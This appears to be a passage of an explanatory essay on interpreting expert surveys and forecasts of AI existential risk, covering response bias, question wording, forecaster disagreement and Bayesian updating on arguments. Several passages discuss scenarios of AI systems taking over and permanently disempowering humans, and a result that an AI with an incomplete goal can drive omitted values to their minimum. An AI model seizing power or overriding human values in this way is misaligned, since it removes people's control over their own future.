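According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. On average, they gave an 18.3% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

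If the people who didn't reply would have said 5% on average (an invented figure), the average for everyone invited would be only about 6%. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but the worried members of each group may still have been more likely to reply. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less.

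The question also covers loss of power, which is different from value loss. If AI systems took over and faithfully carried on human values, people would have lost power but their values would survive. Those values could also be lost with people still in charge, if people edited away most of what they now care about. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines after the 2023 round that announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out the part of the question about losing power.

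Small differences in wording can have large effects on estimates. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when it would be possible to automate every occupation. The table shows the years by which they thought there was a 50% chance of each.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
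| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, says that the two 2023 answers can't both make sense, and mostly disregards the later date. Answers about risk seem steadier, though they still varied by a factor of two. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the 2023 survey asked about extinction or something similar in four ways, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

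Estimates depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a public event at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before the event began. The 1,321 researchers who answered a slightly different version of the question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

Prominent researchers also give figures that are hard to compare. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says there is more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Only Hubinger's estimate has a deadline, so the two may disagree less than they seem to.

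Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the median answer from 241 AI models matched the researchers' latest median. The models probably learned the 10% figure from published surveys, so their answers shouldn't be counted as 241 independent estimates.

### Has anyone asked about speed and loss together?

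No published survey seems to have collected separate estimates of the chance of value loss for fast and slow takeoff. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covers an "intelligence explosion" and extinction in separate questions. Anyone with the individual answers could check whether researchers who expect an explosion are more worried about extinction, if enough of them answered both. But a difference between the two groups might not be due to takeoff speed, because those who expect an explosion might also think alignment is harder at any speed.

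The news site Cybernews came closer in October 2026, when it asked 103 researchers whether a self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. The sample is small, "very plausible" isn't a probability, and Cybernews didn't ask about AI that improves slowly.

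Even a direct question about speed can easily be misread. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23%. FRI first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a reader objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The two differ because an expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" while being certain that the majority would not.

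For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), FRI also brought together 22 people to study why forecasters disagree. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), gave 0.12%. After weeks of debate, neither group had moved much toward the other. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

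The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. This question covered more kinds of harm, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that the groups disagreed partly about timing, and that the skeptics doubted AI would do great harm soon more than they doubted it ever could. Neither forecast shows how the group would compare a six-month takeoff with a twenty-year one.

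### The forecasters' record

Nobody has a track record of predicting value loss, but people have often underestimated AI progress. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025, including predictions of the best score AI would reach by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's new o3 model scored 24% before the end of 2024. That was already higher than the median prediction for the end of 2025 made before o3 was announced.

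Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys have also kept moving their dates earlier. In 2016, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply by 2061. By 2024, that date had moved 19 years earlier, to 2042. Forecasters who are surprised several times in the same direction should probably suspect that they are still adjusting too slowly, though a few such surprises can be bad luck.

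This gives the forecaster a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. It may also slightly raise her estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, although progress on mathematics problems before human-level AI is indirect evidence about what comes after. It is almost no evidence about whether a fast takeoff would lose human values, because someone who underestimates test scores can still be too pessimistic about other questions.

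### How much should a new argument change an estimate?

Even new data can be hard to use when outsiders can't examine it. On November 5, 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public report, saying it could help competitors. How much the forecaster should raise her probability of a fast takeoff depends on how much she trusts METR and how much METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

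Some reactions to the news can't be scored for accuracy. Mother Jones quotes Christiano as saying there is a "reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. He gave no number, so if nothing happens by May, nobody will be able to say whether he was wrong.

A purely verbal argument should change her estimate less. It is evidence only to the extent that she would be more likely to meet such a convincing argument if its conclusion were true. A skilled writer can make a good case for many false claims about superintelligence, since no experiment will prove them wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that she would have a 90% chance of meeting a convincing essay on why fast takeoffs end in loss if that were true, and a 60% chance if it weren't. The essay then favors its conclusion by 3 to 2, which raises her estimate of the chance of loss in a fast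 takeoff from 70% to 78% and her overall estimate from 49% to 51%.

She can check whether she is overreacting by asking how far she would have lowered her total if the essay had not convinced her. Suppose she is 80% sure beforehand that it will. If being convinced would raise her total from 49% to 55%, then being unconvinced should lower it to 25%. Otherwise she would expect reading the essay to raise her total on average. Hardly anyone would drop 24 points because of one weak essay. If a weak essay would lower her total only to 47%, a convincing one should raise it only to 49.5%.

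A larger change to her estimate makes sense if the argument includes something she had overlooked entirely, as the forecasters in Istanbul may have overlooked Poland. It also makes sense if she can check the steps herself. For example, anyone with enough mathematics can check Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that an AI with an incomplete goal can drive whatever the goal omits to its lowest level. She then only has to judge whether a real AI would be enough like the one in their model.
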